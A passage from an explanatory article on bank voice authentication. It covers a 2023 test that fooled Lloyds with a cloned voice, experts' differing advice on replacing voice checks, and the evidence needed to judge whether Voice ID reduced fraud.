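Security specialists disagree about whether these layers justify keeping the voice check. After the Lloyds test, Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, advised organisations to replace voice with multi-factor authentication as soon as possible. Vice judged that most customers were probably still better off with voice login if it protected them from more common frauds such as phishing, but that this might not hold for public figures, whose voices are easy to find online. Both views date from 2023, when cloning a voice well enough to fool Lloyds took minutes of speech and several failed attempts.

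Dropping the voice check could make fraud easier if the service instead asks for the customer's date of birth or mother's maiden name, but it does little to weaken security if the service instead relies on a key on a registered phone.

The fall in fraud at Lloyds would be the best evidence for the banks' case, but the bank gave Vice no figures. Other security measures introduced at the same time could have caused some of the fall, and thieves could have moved from the phone line to the bank's app or to deceiving customers directly. Because Voice ID is optional, the customers who enrolled may have been more careful than the rest. A fair comparison would need fraud losses per million calls, before and after Voice ID was introduced, for customers with and without it.
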